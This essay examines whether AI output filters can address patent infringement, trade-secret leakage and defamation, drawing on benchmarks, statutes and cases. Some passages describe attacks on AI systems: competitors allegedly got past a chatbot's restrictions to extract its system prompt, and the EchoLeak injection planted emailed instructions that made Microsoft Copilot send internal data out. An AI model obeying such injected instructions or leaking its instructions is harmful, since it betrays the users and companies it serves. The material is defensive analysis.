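More than three million patents are in force in the United States. A provider that served 10 million answers a day and compared each with every patent would make about 30 trillion comparisons a day, so a screening system has to first search for a few likely patents and then examine only those. How well a computer can do either step depends on what the patent covers.

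Design patents protect the appearance of a product, such as the shape of a lamp. Courts ask whether an ordinary observer, familiar with earlier designs, would think the two designs were the same. General-purpose AI agents have done very badly at this comparison, although it seems well suited to image search. *PatentAgentBench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's use of tools. The researchers work for PatSnap, which sells patent-search software.

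In the design test, an agent received a picture of a product and had to find every relevant registered design and mark each as high-risk. Of 27 combinations of model and harness, 26 never succeeded and the other succeeded in 1 of 80 cases. No combination found even one of the right designs in more than 5% of cases. The agents' only tool was a commercial patent-search service, so a system built around image comparison might do much better. The cases also came from Chinese and European decisions that cancelled designs, which are a substitute for infringement rulings.

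Molecules can be described more exactly. A drug patent often covers a family of molecules using a Markush structure, which consists of a drawing of a fixed core with placeholders and a list of the chemical groups that may fill each placeholder. A molecule belongs to the family only if its core matches and every placeholder holds a permitted group.

In *Intelligent System for Automated Molecular Patent Infringement Assessment*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) assembled 240 molecule-patent pairs and compared ways of deciding whether the patent covered the molecule. The simplest was Tanimoto similarity, which is the Jaccard index used in deduplication, applied to molecular fragments instead of word sequences. They also tested general language models and their own system, PatentFinder.

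| Method | Covered molecules flagged (%) | Uncovered molecules cleared (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tanimoto similarity above 0.5 | 90.4 | 31.6 |
| GPT-4o, given the patent's text and drawings | 96.1 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the patent as a PDF | 17.3 | 94.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the patent's text and drawings | 86.5 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the drawings converted to text | 81.7 | 62.5 |
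| PatentFinder | 83.7 | 84.6 |

Screening by similarity flags too many molecules because one can closely resemble the patent's core structure and still have a group that the patent doesn't permit. Gemini missed most covered molecules when it read the patent as a PDF. When it received the text and drawings separately, it caught most covered molecules but cleared only half of the uncovered ones. When the researchers converted the drawings into a line of text that encodes the structure, Gemini cleared more of the uncovered molecules but flagged slightly fewer of the covered ones.

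PatentFinder divides the work much as a patent lawyer would. One component extracts the core structure and its conditions from the patent, another works out which group of the molecule sits at each placeholder, and a third checks those groups against the permitted ones. A fact-checking component then compares the results with the original patent claims and sends errors back. In a separate test of 1,000 examples, the model that matches groups to placeholders identified every group correctly in only 66.8%.

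The language models in this test date from 2024, and newer ones may need less help. A harder problem is that each test supplied the relevant patent, which covered the molecule in nearly half the pairs. If a search returned a hundred patents for each molecule and only one covered it, about 5% of PatentFinder's warnings would be correct. Even a correct warning may not mean infringement, since US law lets drug developers make and test patented molecules to gather data for the Food and Drug Administration.

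Biological sequences are the easiest to compare. A patent may cover any protein whose sequence is at least 90% identical to a listed one, which allows up to 20 substitutions in a protein of 200 amino acids. Standard software can align two sequences and count the differences in under a second. Applicants also have to file their sequences in a machine-readable format, which makes the reference list unusually clean. But many patent claims also require a function, for example that the enzyme break down a certain plastic, and a matching sequence doesn't prove that a protein has that function.

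### Searching for software and method patents

The watering function has no structure to align, so a screening system has to recognise that `abs(w - mid) <= 10` discards outliers and that somebody's patent describes doing so.

Hu and colleagues tested AI agents on a task close to this one. They took 60 cases in which courts in China, the United States or Europe had ruled that a product infringed patents, and gave each agent a technical description of the product. The agent had to search for patents and label the high-risk ones. It passed a case only if it found every patent the court had ruled infringed and labeled each as high-risk. The best agents, which used Claude Opus 5, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, passed 55% of cases. The agent with Opus 5 found about 75% of the patents in a case on average, so it often found some and missed others.

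Results depended a good deal on the harness. GPT-5.6-Sol passed 28% of cases in one harness and 45% in another. In a third, it found more of the patents than in either of the other two, but failed to mark many of them as high-risk.

These figures are encouraging for a search through millions of documents, and later models may improve on them. They are much weaker evidence of how well a filter would work, because the scoring ignored false alarms. An agent could list dozens of irrelevant patents without losing points. The products described were also ones that courts had already found to infringe, whereas most chatbot answers don't infringe any patent.

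Once the system has found a patent, it has to draw up the claim chart. In another of Hu and colleagues' tests, agents divided a text into technical features and decided whether comparison documents disclosed each one. The best agent was right 74% of the time. Such errors compound under the all-elements rule, because when a function performs all four steps of a patent claim, the system must recognise all four to detect the infringement. If it recognised each step 74% of the time and its errors were independent, it would detect the infringement only about 30% of the time. Real errors are probably not independent, but a claim with more elements still gives the system more chances to go wrong.

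Research on novelty tests the same skill on a larger scale. A patent office refuses a patent claim as not novel if a single earlier document discloses every element, so the examiner compares the elements with a document much as a court compares them with a product. Knappich, Hätty and colleagues (2026), in *Is It Novel and Why?*, collected 3,658 patent claims in computing and related fields from European Patent Office records, half of them novel over the closest earlier document. The best language model, Qwen3.5-397B, classified 70.7% correctly when the researchers combined several attempts, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

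A small classifier that never saw the earlier document scored 75.2%. It had learned patterns of wording, since applicants often narrow a refused patent claim by adding phrases that begin with "wherein" or "characterised". The language model still scored 67.5% on a balanced set of claims that this classifier had got wrong, so it had apparently been comparing the documents. A vendor's accuracy figure for patent screening could easily come from similar wording patterns.

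Knappich and colleagues also tried having the model examine each feature separately before giving an overall answer, as a claim chart requires. This raised Qwen3.5-397B's score for identifying new features from 44.7 to 59.7 out of 100. But its accuracy on the whole patent claim fell from 69.1% to 63.3%, and it became much more likely to decide that nothing was new. A chart may therefore be more useful to a lawyer, who can check each row, than to a filter that acts on the final answer.

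Models also tend to report conflicts with earlier work that don't exist. *PatRe* (2026), which tests models as patent examiners, found that they frequently did this when an application deserved approval. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, made the right decision as little as 9.7% of the time. GPT-4o's tendency to flag most molecules is a similar error. Infringing answers are rare, so a filter would already have low precision, and this bias would lower it further.

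Checking every output this way would take too much computation. Knappich and colleagues' simpler method used about 17,000 input tokens to compare one patent claim with one document, and the feature-by-feature method used about 129,000. With the simpler method, checking an answer against 20 candidate patents would take 340,000 tokens, hundreds of times the length of a typical answer. A system could avoid most of that by reading only the claims, but courts interpret a claim's terms partly from the rest of the patent.

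A system can easily discard patents that have expired or lapsed by looking up their status. Many lapse early because their owners stop paying the fees. Validity is harder to check, and it matters because courts won't enforce an invalid patent claim. Hu and colleagues asked AI agents to find the earlier documents that officials had relied on in challenges to granted patents. The best agent found 55% of them on average, and most found less than a third.

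On this evidence, blocking answers would be a mistake, because the tools miss too much and their false-positive rate on ordinary answers is unknown. Explaining a patented invention is also usually lawful, and governments publish patents so that people can learn from them. The tools make more sense when a user is about to manufacture or sell something. A company preparing to ship 10,000 greenhouse controllers can spend an hour on a search and pay a lawyer to read the results. A product for drug or engineering design could offer that search as a final step, while a general chatbot could suggest one when a user mentions plans to sell.

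### Does looking for patents make things worse?

Many companies tell their engineers not to read competitors' patents because they worry that knowing about a patent makes the company easier to sue for inducement and could increase the damages it owes if it loses. A US court can increase damages up to threefold, mostly against wilful infringers, so a $2 million award could become $6 million. A screening system would produce dated records naming the patents concerned, which could be used as evidence that the company knew about them.

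This objection is strong for a provider deciding whether to screen every answer, because US law doesn't require it to look for infringement. Klarquist cites a 2020 appeals decision that approved a jury instruction that merely failing to stop or prevent infringement is not inducement. Congress has also barred patent owners from using a company's failure to obtain legal advice as proof of wilfulness or of intent to induce. A provider's general awareness that some of its billions of answers must describe patented inventions is probably too vague for wilful blindness, which requires a belief that infringement is highly probable.

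But knowledge alone doesn't make a provider liable. After the Hikma decision, the patent owner must also show that the provider took active steps to encourage infringement, and warning a user that a design may fall within a named patent discourages it. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Holds That To State A Claim For Inducing Patent Infringement* (2026) describes the decision as building on a recent copyright ruling about the internet provider Cox, so the Court has taken a similar approach in both fields. Unreliable flags also don't establish that anyone infringes. If only one in twenty is right, a provider that receives one has reason to investigate but hardly knows that its user's plans are unlawful. More accurate flags would weaken this defence because they would be better evidence of what the provider knew.

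The balance is different for the user who makes or sells the product, who is liable even without knowing about the patent. Skipping the search therefore doesn't prevent infringement. A warning before production gives the maker of the greenhouse controllers a chance to buy a licence or drop the outlier step. Finding the problem after 10,000 have shipped could mean a recall. The search increases the maker's legal risk mainly if it finds a serious problem and the maker carries on anyway.

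Even without screening, a provider can learn of a patent if the owner writes to it. If the notice identifies a patent claim and an infringing output, the provider will find it hard to plead ignorance, but it will also have only one patent to screen for instead of millions. It can have a lawyer interpret the claim once, and then check only answers about automatic watering. The filter would still have to distinguish the function with step (b) from the one without it, but the provider could test it on both.

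A provider might show each warning to the user and keep no record, hoping to avoid knowledge of possible infringement. Routine deletion to protect users' privacy is easy to defend. Deleting the results so that nobody at the company learns what they contain looks more like the deliberate avoidance in *Global-Tech*. If a company adopted such a policy after receiving credible warnings about a particular patent, a court could treat it as having known all along.

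## Can a filter protect trade secrets?

Patents are public, but a company that relies on trade secret law keeps its information secret, so a filter would have to detect information that its designers have usually never seen. The law protects that information only against people who obtain, disclose or use it wrongfully.

Suppose a glue manufacturer discovers that its resin bonds far better after 11 minutes at 140 °C. If a chatbot tells a competitor to "bake the resin at 284 °F for eleven minutes", it reveals the secret without matching any line of the manufacturer's manual. The same answer would be harmless if a trade journal had already published the recipe.

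### What counts as misappropriation?

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets trade secret owners sue in US federal courts. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), almost any business, scientific or technical information can qualify. The owner must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have value because it isn't generally known. Others who could profit from it must also be unable to find it out readily by proper means. The curing step probably qualifies if the glue company restricts access to its manuals and rivals would need long experiments to find the right temperature and time.

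Anyone may still discover the step independently or by reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it was made. To win, the owner must prove misappropriation. Acquiring a secret is misappropriation if the person knew or had reason to know that it was obtained by improper means, such as theft, bribery, misrepresentation or breach of a duty of secrecy. Disclosing or using a secret without consent is misappropriation if the person learned it by improper means, or had reason to know that it came from a thief or from someone who owed the owner a duty of secrecy. A person who learns a secret by accident can also become liable if they have reason to know of the mistake before materially changing their position, for example by building a factory around the process.

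"Reason to know" is easier to prove than the knowledge required for inducing patent infringement. It also makes notice important, because a provider that doesn't know where a curing recipe came from may have reason to know that it was stolen once the glue company sends it evidence of a theft.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) sets similar tests, which EU countries have written into national law. The information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. It is secret if the people who normally deal with such information don't generally know it and can't readily access it, either as a whole or in the precise arrangement of its parts. A new combination of familiar steps can therefore qualify. The directive also allows independent discovery and the testing of lawfully obtained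 products. Disclosing a secret is unlawful if the person knew, or should have known, that it came from someone who was disclosing it unlawfully.

### How a secret can reach an answer

A model might have memorised the secret. Suppose a former employee posts the glue manual on an obscure forum and a provider's crawler collects the page. The manual could still be a secret. Sprankling's *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* cites a California appeals decision under which information on the internet can remain a secret if the posting is too obscure or short-lived for competitors to learn of it. But a provider that collected the page along with billions of others would rarely have reason to know that someone had broken a duty by posting it. If its model then outputs the secret, that is probably not misappropriation until the glue company notifies the provider.

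The provider's position is worse if its own crawler behaved improperly. In *Compulife v. Newman*, which the law firm Troutman describes in *The Secret Formula* (2025), anyone could look up individual insurance quotes on the plaintiff's public website. The defendants used a program to collect millions of quotes, and a federal appeals court found that they had wrongfully acquired a trade secret, the database behind the site. Because the defendants had targeted one company's database, the ruling is a weak precedent against ordinary web crawling.

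A secret can also enter the training data through users' inputs. For example, an engineer at the glue company might paste the curing instructions into a chatbot to get a clearer version. The provider then trains its next model on the chat, and that model later gives the step to a rival. Whether this is misappropriation depends largely on the contract. If the provider had promised confidentiality and agreed not to train on the company's data, it would be using information it had a duty to protect. Consumer terms often promise much less. According to the law blog Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), OpenAI's enterprise terms protect confidentiality but ChatGPT's ordinary terms don't, although users can opt out of training.

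*Trinidad v. OpenAI* shows how an owner can lose trade secret protection under weak terms. The plaintiff, who had no lawyer, accused OpenAI of misappropriating frameworks for AI development that she had created with ChatGPT. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* reports that the court dismissed her trade secret case because she had voluntarily shared the frameworks with OpenAI and hadn't alleged any reasonable measures to keep them secret. The court relied on a Supreme Court decision that owners lose their property right in a secret if they tell it to people who have no duty to keep it confidential.

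IPWatchdog concludes that sharing confidential information with a public AI platform, without safeguards, is legally equivalent to disclosing it to the world. That goes further than *Trinidad* requires. The plaintiff in that case had alleged no precautions, and a trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts. The case also leaves open what happens when an employee pastes in an employer's secret against company policy. The employer could point to its rules, staff training and access limits as reasonable measures. But to hold the AI provider liable, the employer would need to show that the provider had reason to know of the employee's breach.

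Inside a company, the usual danger is retrieval, since many firms run assistants that search internal documents and pass the relevant ones to a model. If the glue company's assistant quotes the manual to a sales trainee, the company has disclosed its secret to its own employee, and neither has misappropriated it. If the trainee then takes the recipe to a rival in breach of a confidentiality agreement, the trainee has misappropriated it. Repeated internal leaks might also weaken the company's argument that it took reasonable measures to keep the recipe secret. An outside vendor that gave one customer's files to another would have a harder defence, because it knew it held both customers' files in confidence.

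Finally, a model can infer a secret it has never seen. It might combine the glue's safety data sheet, a supplier's catalogue and published research on similar resins, and conclude that the curing temperature is probably about 140 °C. Troutman suggests that a court could treat this as lawful reverse engineering if the user acted properly. Removing the manual from the training data would not prevent the inference, since every source the model used is public.

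### Is a secret still secret if AI can work it out?

If a model can infer the curing step from public facts, the glue company may no longer have a trade secret. To decide whether information is readily ascertainable, courts usually look at the time, effort and expense needed to acquire it. Sprankling argues that courts have always meant human effort. The Restatement, an influential summary of US law, advises that a secret isn't readily ascertainable just because it could theoretically be pieced together from scattered publications. In one case, a court protected the identities of potential fireworks customers partly because the owners had found them through hundreds of hours of cold-calling, but an AI system might find such customers, or piece together scattered publications, in minutes.

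Sprankling thinks that courts will inevitably adopt a test based on what AI can discover, and that some customer lists, price data and software code will lose protection. He also expects courts to demand stronger precautions, such as better encryption and keeping some information out of digital form.

IPWatchdog is more cautious, noting that no reported decision has settled the question and that the fear that most secrets will become readily ascertainable may overstate what the technology can do. It also mentions that the change could be welcome, because information anyone can easily derive from public sources arguably doesn't deserve protection. However, Written Description describes an empirical study suggesting that judges and jurors are more likely to find misappropriation when the defendant used AI to get the information.

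Sprankling suggests that an advanced AI program might easily duplicate the Coca-Cola formula. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Gershenson and Pope, 2026) describes a YouTuber who developed a "chemically identical" recipe, which took him a year and sophisticated laboratory equipment. His reverse engineering was lawful, but few courts would call it easy. The glue recipe is similar, because a model can suggest 140 °C but can suggest 130 °C or 150 °C just as readily, and someone still has to test the glue. Sprankling's prediction is more convincing for a customer list or a piece of code, which an AI system can both produce and check.

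Proving what AI could have worked out will be difficult. A defendant could show the court a chatbot reciting the curing step, but the prompt might contain hints from someone who already knew the answer, or the model might have memorised a leaked copy of the manual. A fairer test would use a prompt without hints and a model trained before the leak. Even then, a newer model might work out a step that an older one could not, so an entry on a filter's reference list could stop being a secret without anyone leaking it.

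### The OpenEvidence dispute

OpenEvidence, which offers an AI assistant for doctors, filed separate suits against two competitors, Pathway Medical and Doximity. It accused them of using its chatbot to extract its secret system prompt, the instructions that tell a model how to respond to users. OpenEvidence calls the prompt a "crown jewel". According to Troutman, OpenEvidence alleged that the Pathway defendants logged in with false credentials, then wrote prompts that got past the model's restrictions. Both companies asked the court to dismiss the cases. Doximity then bought Pathway, and by late October 2025 only the suit against Doximity remained.

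Gershenson and Pope write that a court could see such prompting as an improper means of acquiring a secret, especially if it breaks the platform's terms of use, or as something closer to reverse engineering. The use of false credentials would help OpenEvidence's case, since federal law lists misrepresentation as an improper means. The case would be much harder against a person who logged in honestly and asked the chatbot for its instructions.

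A verbatim-match filter is unusually well suited to system prompts. The provider wrote the text, can store it safely, and rarely has a good reason to output long stretches of it. Users can get around the filter by asking for a French translation or a summary, but even an imperfect filter could have legal value. Written Description says that an owner has arguably not taken reasonable precautions if users can extract the information with simple prompts. Gershenson and Pope note that stronger defences make a prompt harder to extract and more likely to qualify as a trade secret.

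### The dispute over a CRISPR-like system

When a model writes something that a rival or researcher had kept private, the text alone doesn't show how the model arrived at it. A 2026 scientific dispute illustrates the problem, although it is about credit for a discovery and is not a trade secret lawsuit.

Anthropic announced on 23 September, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), that its Claude models had made a discovery with only high-level direction from scientists. About 950 AI agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found, in viruses that infect bacteria, a known type of enzyme alongside a partner gene and a long series of DNA repeats. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knows what the new system does.

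Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had shared unpublished work with Claude. The New York Times reported his account, which also appeared in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), he was concerned that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to the transcripts.

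Mestre later told CNN that the two groups had "essentially the same finding" (Hunt, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). He didn't allege deliberate copying. He said he couldn't demonstrate it, and thought it more plausible that existing knowledge and human direction had played a larger part than Anthropic suggested (Recul, *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?*, 2026). Anthropic didn't answer CNN's request for comment.

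The best public evidence for an independent discovery comes from Anthropic's own technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues). It cites transcripts in which Claude examined the DNA directly and recognised the unusual repeats. The transcripts cover the search but not the model's training, so they can't rule out an earlier influence. Anthropic's denial covers training, but outsiders can't check it. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the Times that many scientists already knew about these systems, so knowledge common in the field may also have contributed. Claude's description of the enzymes could be the same whichever explanation is right.

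A company's terms don't settle such a question either. IPWatchdog reports that in *United States v. Heppner*, a case about legal privilege, a federal judge noted that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' inputs and Claude's outputs. The policy is evidence of what the company could do with chats, but not of what it did with Mestre's. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that Mestre said he would stop using Claude despite the denial.

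If the glue company made a similar complaint, the result would depend on facts that the AI's answer doesn't contain. Independent derivation would be lawful. Training on the company's chats after promising not to could be misappropriation, while training on chats that an owner had shared under weak consumer terms might not be. A court could order the provider to produce its training records and logs, but a filter checks only the text of the answer, in a fraction of a second.

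### Why there can be no shared list of secrets

A filter could catch the glue recipe if the recipe were on its reference list. But sending formulas to every AI company would make a leak much more likely, and other problems would remain even if every company had perfect security.

Because trade secrets arise without registration, a provider would have no official record to check submissions against. A company could submit common industry knowledge to make chatbots less useful to its rivals. Two manufacturers can also lawfully hold the same secret if each discovered it independently. If one submitted the secret and the filter blocked it for everyone, the other couldn't get help with its own process. This would give the first manufacturer a kind of monopoly that trade secret law doesn't provide.

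The filter could even reveal the secret. A competitor could write a script that asks about every plausible combination of temperature and time, and the one the chatbot refused to discuss would be the secret.

A company could send the provider hashes of its secrets instead of the secrets themselves, but anyone with the hashes could still recover a secret by guessing sentences and hashing the guesses. The glue company would run "Heat the resin to 140 °C for 11 minutes" through a hash function and send only the resulting number. The provider would hash each sentence of an answer and look for the same number. Nobody can easily calculate the original sentence from a good cryptographic hash. However, with 201 whole temperatures from 100 to 300 °C and 60 whole-minute durations, this sentence has only 12,060 versions, and a laptop could test them all in under a second.

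Adding a secret key to the hash calculation would protect the list of fingerprints from an outside thief, but not from the provider, which needs the key to check answers. A fingerprint would also fail to match if the model converted the temperature to Fahrenheit. Hashing therefore works best for long documents that nobody could guess, and worst for a short formula or setting, which may be the most valuable part of the document.

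### What a company can do with its own secrets

A company already has its own secrets, knows which employees may see them, and can decide how many false alarms to accept. Data-loss prevention (DLP) software inspects what employees send out of the company, including emails, file uploads and chatbot prompts. It looks for patterns such as account numbers, for labels such as "confidential", and for fingerprints of stored documents.

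A DLP program can fingerprint a document by hashing its overlapping word sequences. A 20-word sentence contains 13 sequences of eight words. If an employee changes the tenth word, eight of those sequences no longer match but five still do, which may be enough to raise an alert. If the employee rewrites the whole sentence, none may match.

Checking employees' prompts still relies on text matching, but this works better on prompts than on answers because employees often paste text in unchanged. Secrets may also make up a larger share of a company's own traffic. In an illustrative case, a company's staff send 50,000 prompts a day, 100 of which contain secret material. A filter with a 70% detection rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate would catch 70 of those and wrongly flag about 50 others, a precision of 58%. The same filter on a public chatbot would have far lower precision, because a much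 smaller share of the traffic would contain any one company's secrets.

DLP can also fail because of bugs. In early 2026 Microsoft confirmed that one had let its Copilot assistant summarise emails labelled confidential, even where a customer's DLP policy should have prevented it. Company software also can't inspect a prompt that an employee types into a personal account on a personal phone. IPWatchdog recommends banning personal accounts for company work, but warns that a complete ban on AI would encourage employees to evade it.

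For internal assistants, permission-aware retrieval is a better safeguard than trying to recognise secrets in the finished answer. When the system indexes a document, it stores the list of people allowed to open it. When the sales trainee asks a question, the system searches only documents that the trainee is allowed to open, so the model never receives the glue manual and can't quote it. This check requires only the user's identity and permissions, so it works without determining whether the manual contains a trade secret.

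The check must happen before the model reads the documents, because giving the model everything and relying on it to protect secrets works badly. *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), a paper by Salesforce researchers, tested AI agents on business tasks such as sales and customer service. The agents showed almost no awareness of confidentiality by default. Explicit instructions improved this, but often made the agents worse at the tasks.

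Permissions only work if they are set correctly. If the glue company mistakenly shared its research folder with all staff, the assistant will make the manual much easier for any of them to find. Permissions also don't stop an authorised user's assistant from sending information elsewhere. In 2025 security researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could email an employee hidden instructions that made the assistant send internal data to the attacker, using the employee's own access. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had affected no customers. Blocking unapproved links and connections to outside servers can limit such attacks.

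### Keeping secrets out of the model

The simplest protection against memorisation is to exclude a company's inputs from training. IPWatchdog argues that a business contract forbidding training and disclosure is comparable to a non-disclosure agreement and could count towards reasonable measures to keep the secret, though it probably wouldn't be enough by itself. Such a contract doesn't remove copies of the secret that are already on the web. The provider may also keep some chats to detect abuse, so the company still has to rely on the provider's security.

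It is uncertain how often a model would leak a secret in its training data. In Barmina and colleagues' tests, open models copied far more when prompted with the opening of a training document than with everyday sentences. A rival who lacks the glue manual can't prompt the model with its opening lines, so the more relevant rate is the one for everyday sentences, which was under 1% of outputs. But that rate includes any long copied passage, and most of those aren't secret. It would also miss a curing temperature given in a short sentence.

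Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can influence a model. At each step of training, the algorithm caps the change that a single record can make to the weights, then adds random noise to obscure what remains. Formally, a training procedure *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes *S*,

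Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

Here *S* could be the set of outcomes in which the finished model gives a rival the curing step. The inequality limits how much more likely those outcomes become when the manual is in the training data. A smaller *ε* gives stronger protection, and *δ* is a tiny allowance for cases where the main limit fails.

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights that it had trained this way, with an *ε* of 2. Each record was a sequence of 1,024 tokens. When Google gave the model 50 tokens from training documents, it found no detectable memorisation in the continuations. The protection made the model much less useful, and Google put it at about the level of ordinary models from five years earlier.

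The guarantee weakens when a secret appears in several records. For *k* records, *ε* becomes *kε*, so the multiplier grows exponentially with *k*. The table shows the effect for an *ε* of 2, assuming a model trained without the secret would have a one-in-a-million chance of revealing it. It leaves out *δ*, which also grows with *k*.

| Records containing the secret | Multiplier | Highest chance the guarantee allows |
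|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 in a million |
| 2 | 55 | 55 in a million |
| 5 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 485 million | No limit |

The real chance may be much lower than these limits, but the mathematics no longer guarantees that it is low. A curing step could easily appear in a manual, a training presentation and dozens of emails, worded differently each time, so deduplication would remove few of those passages. A company could restore the guarantee by treating all its documents as one record, but the model would then learn very little from them.

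Unlearning is meant to remove information from a model after training. One common method adjusts the weights to make the unwanted text less probable, while continuing to train on other text so that the model keeps its general abilities. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted text is more reliable but can cost millions of dollars for a large model.

The unlearning methods that require less computation may hide information without removing it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) tested methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge the methods were meant to remove. When the researchers compressed the models by storing each weight in four bits, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. Unlearning had changed the weights so slightly that rounding often undid the changes.

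Unlearning also requires the glue company to tell the provider exactly what to remove, and it's slower than a filter. The same day it receives a notice, the provider can block answers that combine this type of resin with the secret temperature and time, and test the filter on Fahrenheit conversions, paraphrases and translations. The company can limit the extra exposure by making the provider sign a confidentiality agreement before receiving the recipe.

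## When is a provider liable for defamation by its model?

Defamation law covers false statements that harm someone's reputation. A language model can produce such a statement when it hallucinates, meaning that it generates a false statement and presents it as fact. Courts in Georgia, Delaware and Munich have reached different results in such cases, partly because the facts differed and partly because German law requires less of the injured party.

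### What the injured person must prove

Defamation in the United States is mostly state law, but the main elements are similar across states. A claim requires a false statement of fact that would damage the reputation of the person or company suing. Calling a builder boring is an opinion, while writing that he defrauded his customers is a factual statement that a court can test. Readers must be able to tell whom the statement is about. Someone must also have published it, meaning communicated it to at least one person other than its subject. A builder who asks a chatbot about himself therefore has no claim if nobody else sees the false answer.

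The remaining element is fault, and the standard depends on who is suing. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials have had to prove actual malice, and the Supreme Court later extended the rule to public figures. Actual malice means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, not that it acted out of spite. AEI, a Washington think tank, explains recklessness as a high degree of awareness that the statement was probably false, so a publisher who carelessly believes a false story has not acted with actual malice. The plaintiff must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require.

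Defamation is easier for private persons to prove. *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) let states set any standard for them that required some fault, and most chose negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. A private person who proves only negligence usually has to prove actual harm too, such as lost customers or distress. If the statement concerns a public issue, a private person must prove actual malice to win punitive damages or presumed damages (those a court can award without proof of harm).

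Since no employee reads a model's answer before the user does, a plaintiff has to look for fault in how the company built the product or in what it did after learning that an answer was false.

### Why a filter finds nothing to match

Models generate probable text without checking whether it is true, so a hallucination such as the false accusation against Mark Lemley often has no original for a copyright filter to match. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) describes a common error, entity conflation, in which a system combines true facts into a false answer about someone.

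*Keene v. Google*, a federal case in Illinois, may be an example. It concerns AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's AI writes for some searches. The plaintiff, James Keene, is a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that Google said he was serving life without parole, "according to Wikipedia", although the Wikipedia article did not say so. He also alleges that a later summary said he was in Butner, North Carolina.

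Those details fit Larry Hall, the convicted kidnapper whom Keene befriended in prison for the FBI. If the system confused the two men, its sources may have been accurate pages about Hall that did not contain the false sentence about Keene. Adding "serving a life sentence without parole" to a filter's reference list would make the filter flag every accurate report that used those words.

### Walters v. OpenAI

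In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The answer included an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from the foundation. As Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* explains, Walters was not a party to the lawsuit and nobody in it had accused him of embezzlement.

Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. The court refused to dismiss the case at the outset, but on 19 May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when no important fact is in dispute. She gave three independent reasons, which Goldman quotes at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

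One reason was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. He had seen repeated disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses". The version he used also had a data cutoff that predated the lawsuit. He knew within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

Cason also found no fault. Walters argued that releasing a model known to hallucinate was negligent in itself, but she replied that this would be strict liability, because no amount of care could protect a developer. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called its efforts to reduce errors industry-leading. Cason also found that he was a public figure and could not prove actual malice. AEI quotes her finding that there was no evidence "anyone at OpenAI had any way of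 knowing" that the output would probably be false.

Finally, Walters had admitted that he suffered no harm. ABA Journal reports that he couldn't recover punitive damages because he had never asked for a correction or retraction.

The ruling is a weak precedent because it comes from a trial court and concerned a single reader who was unusually well placed to spot the error. Suppose a landlord who knows little about AI reads a model's false claim that a prospective tenant was convicted of fraud, believes it, and turns the tenant away. The tenant is a private person and has suffered real harm. The provider could still rely on Cason's reasoning about negligence, but it would have to defend its precautions against an opposing expert.

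Goldman thinks Walters should never have sued, and says such a poor case offers limited lessons. He also sees a problem with judging care by industry standards, because a company of OpenAI's size largely sets the standard it has to meet, and smaller rivals may struggle to meet it.

Disclaimers may protect providers less in the future. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, argues that as people trust AI more in everyday and professional decisions, it becomes harder to assume that they don't read its answers as fact. A provider that markets its chatbot as a research tool would also find it harder to argue that no reasonable user believes the chatbot's answers.

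### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and political activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case in July 2026 (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). At that stage a Delaware court accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations and asks only whether he could conceivably win, so the ruling does not establish what Google's systems did.

Starbuck alleges that he began complaining in December 2023, after Google's Bard chatbot falsely linked him to a white supremacist. He posted on X and tagged Google's chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024, after he posted again, the employee wrote that she had tried and failed to help and had handed in her resignation. On 31 July and 12 August 2025, he sent letters that reached Google's legal department.

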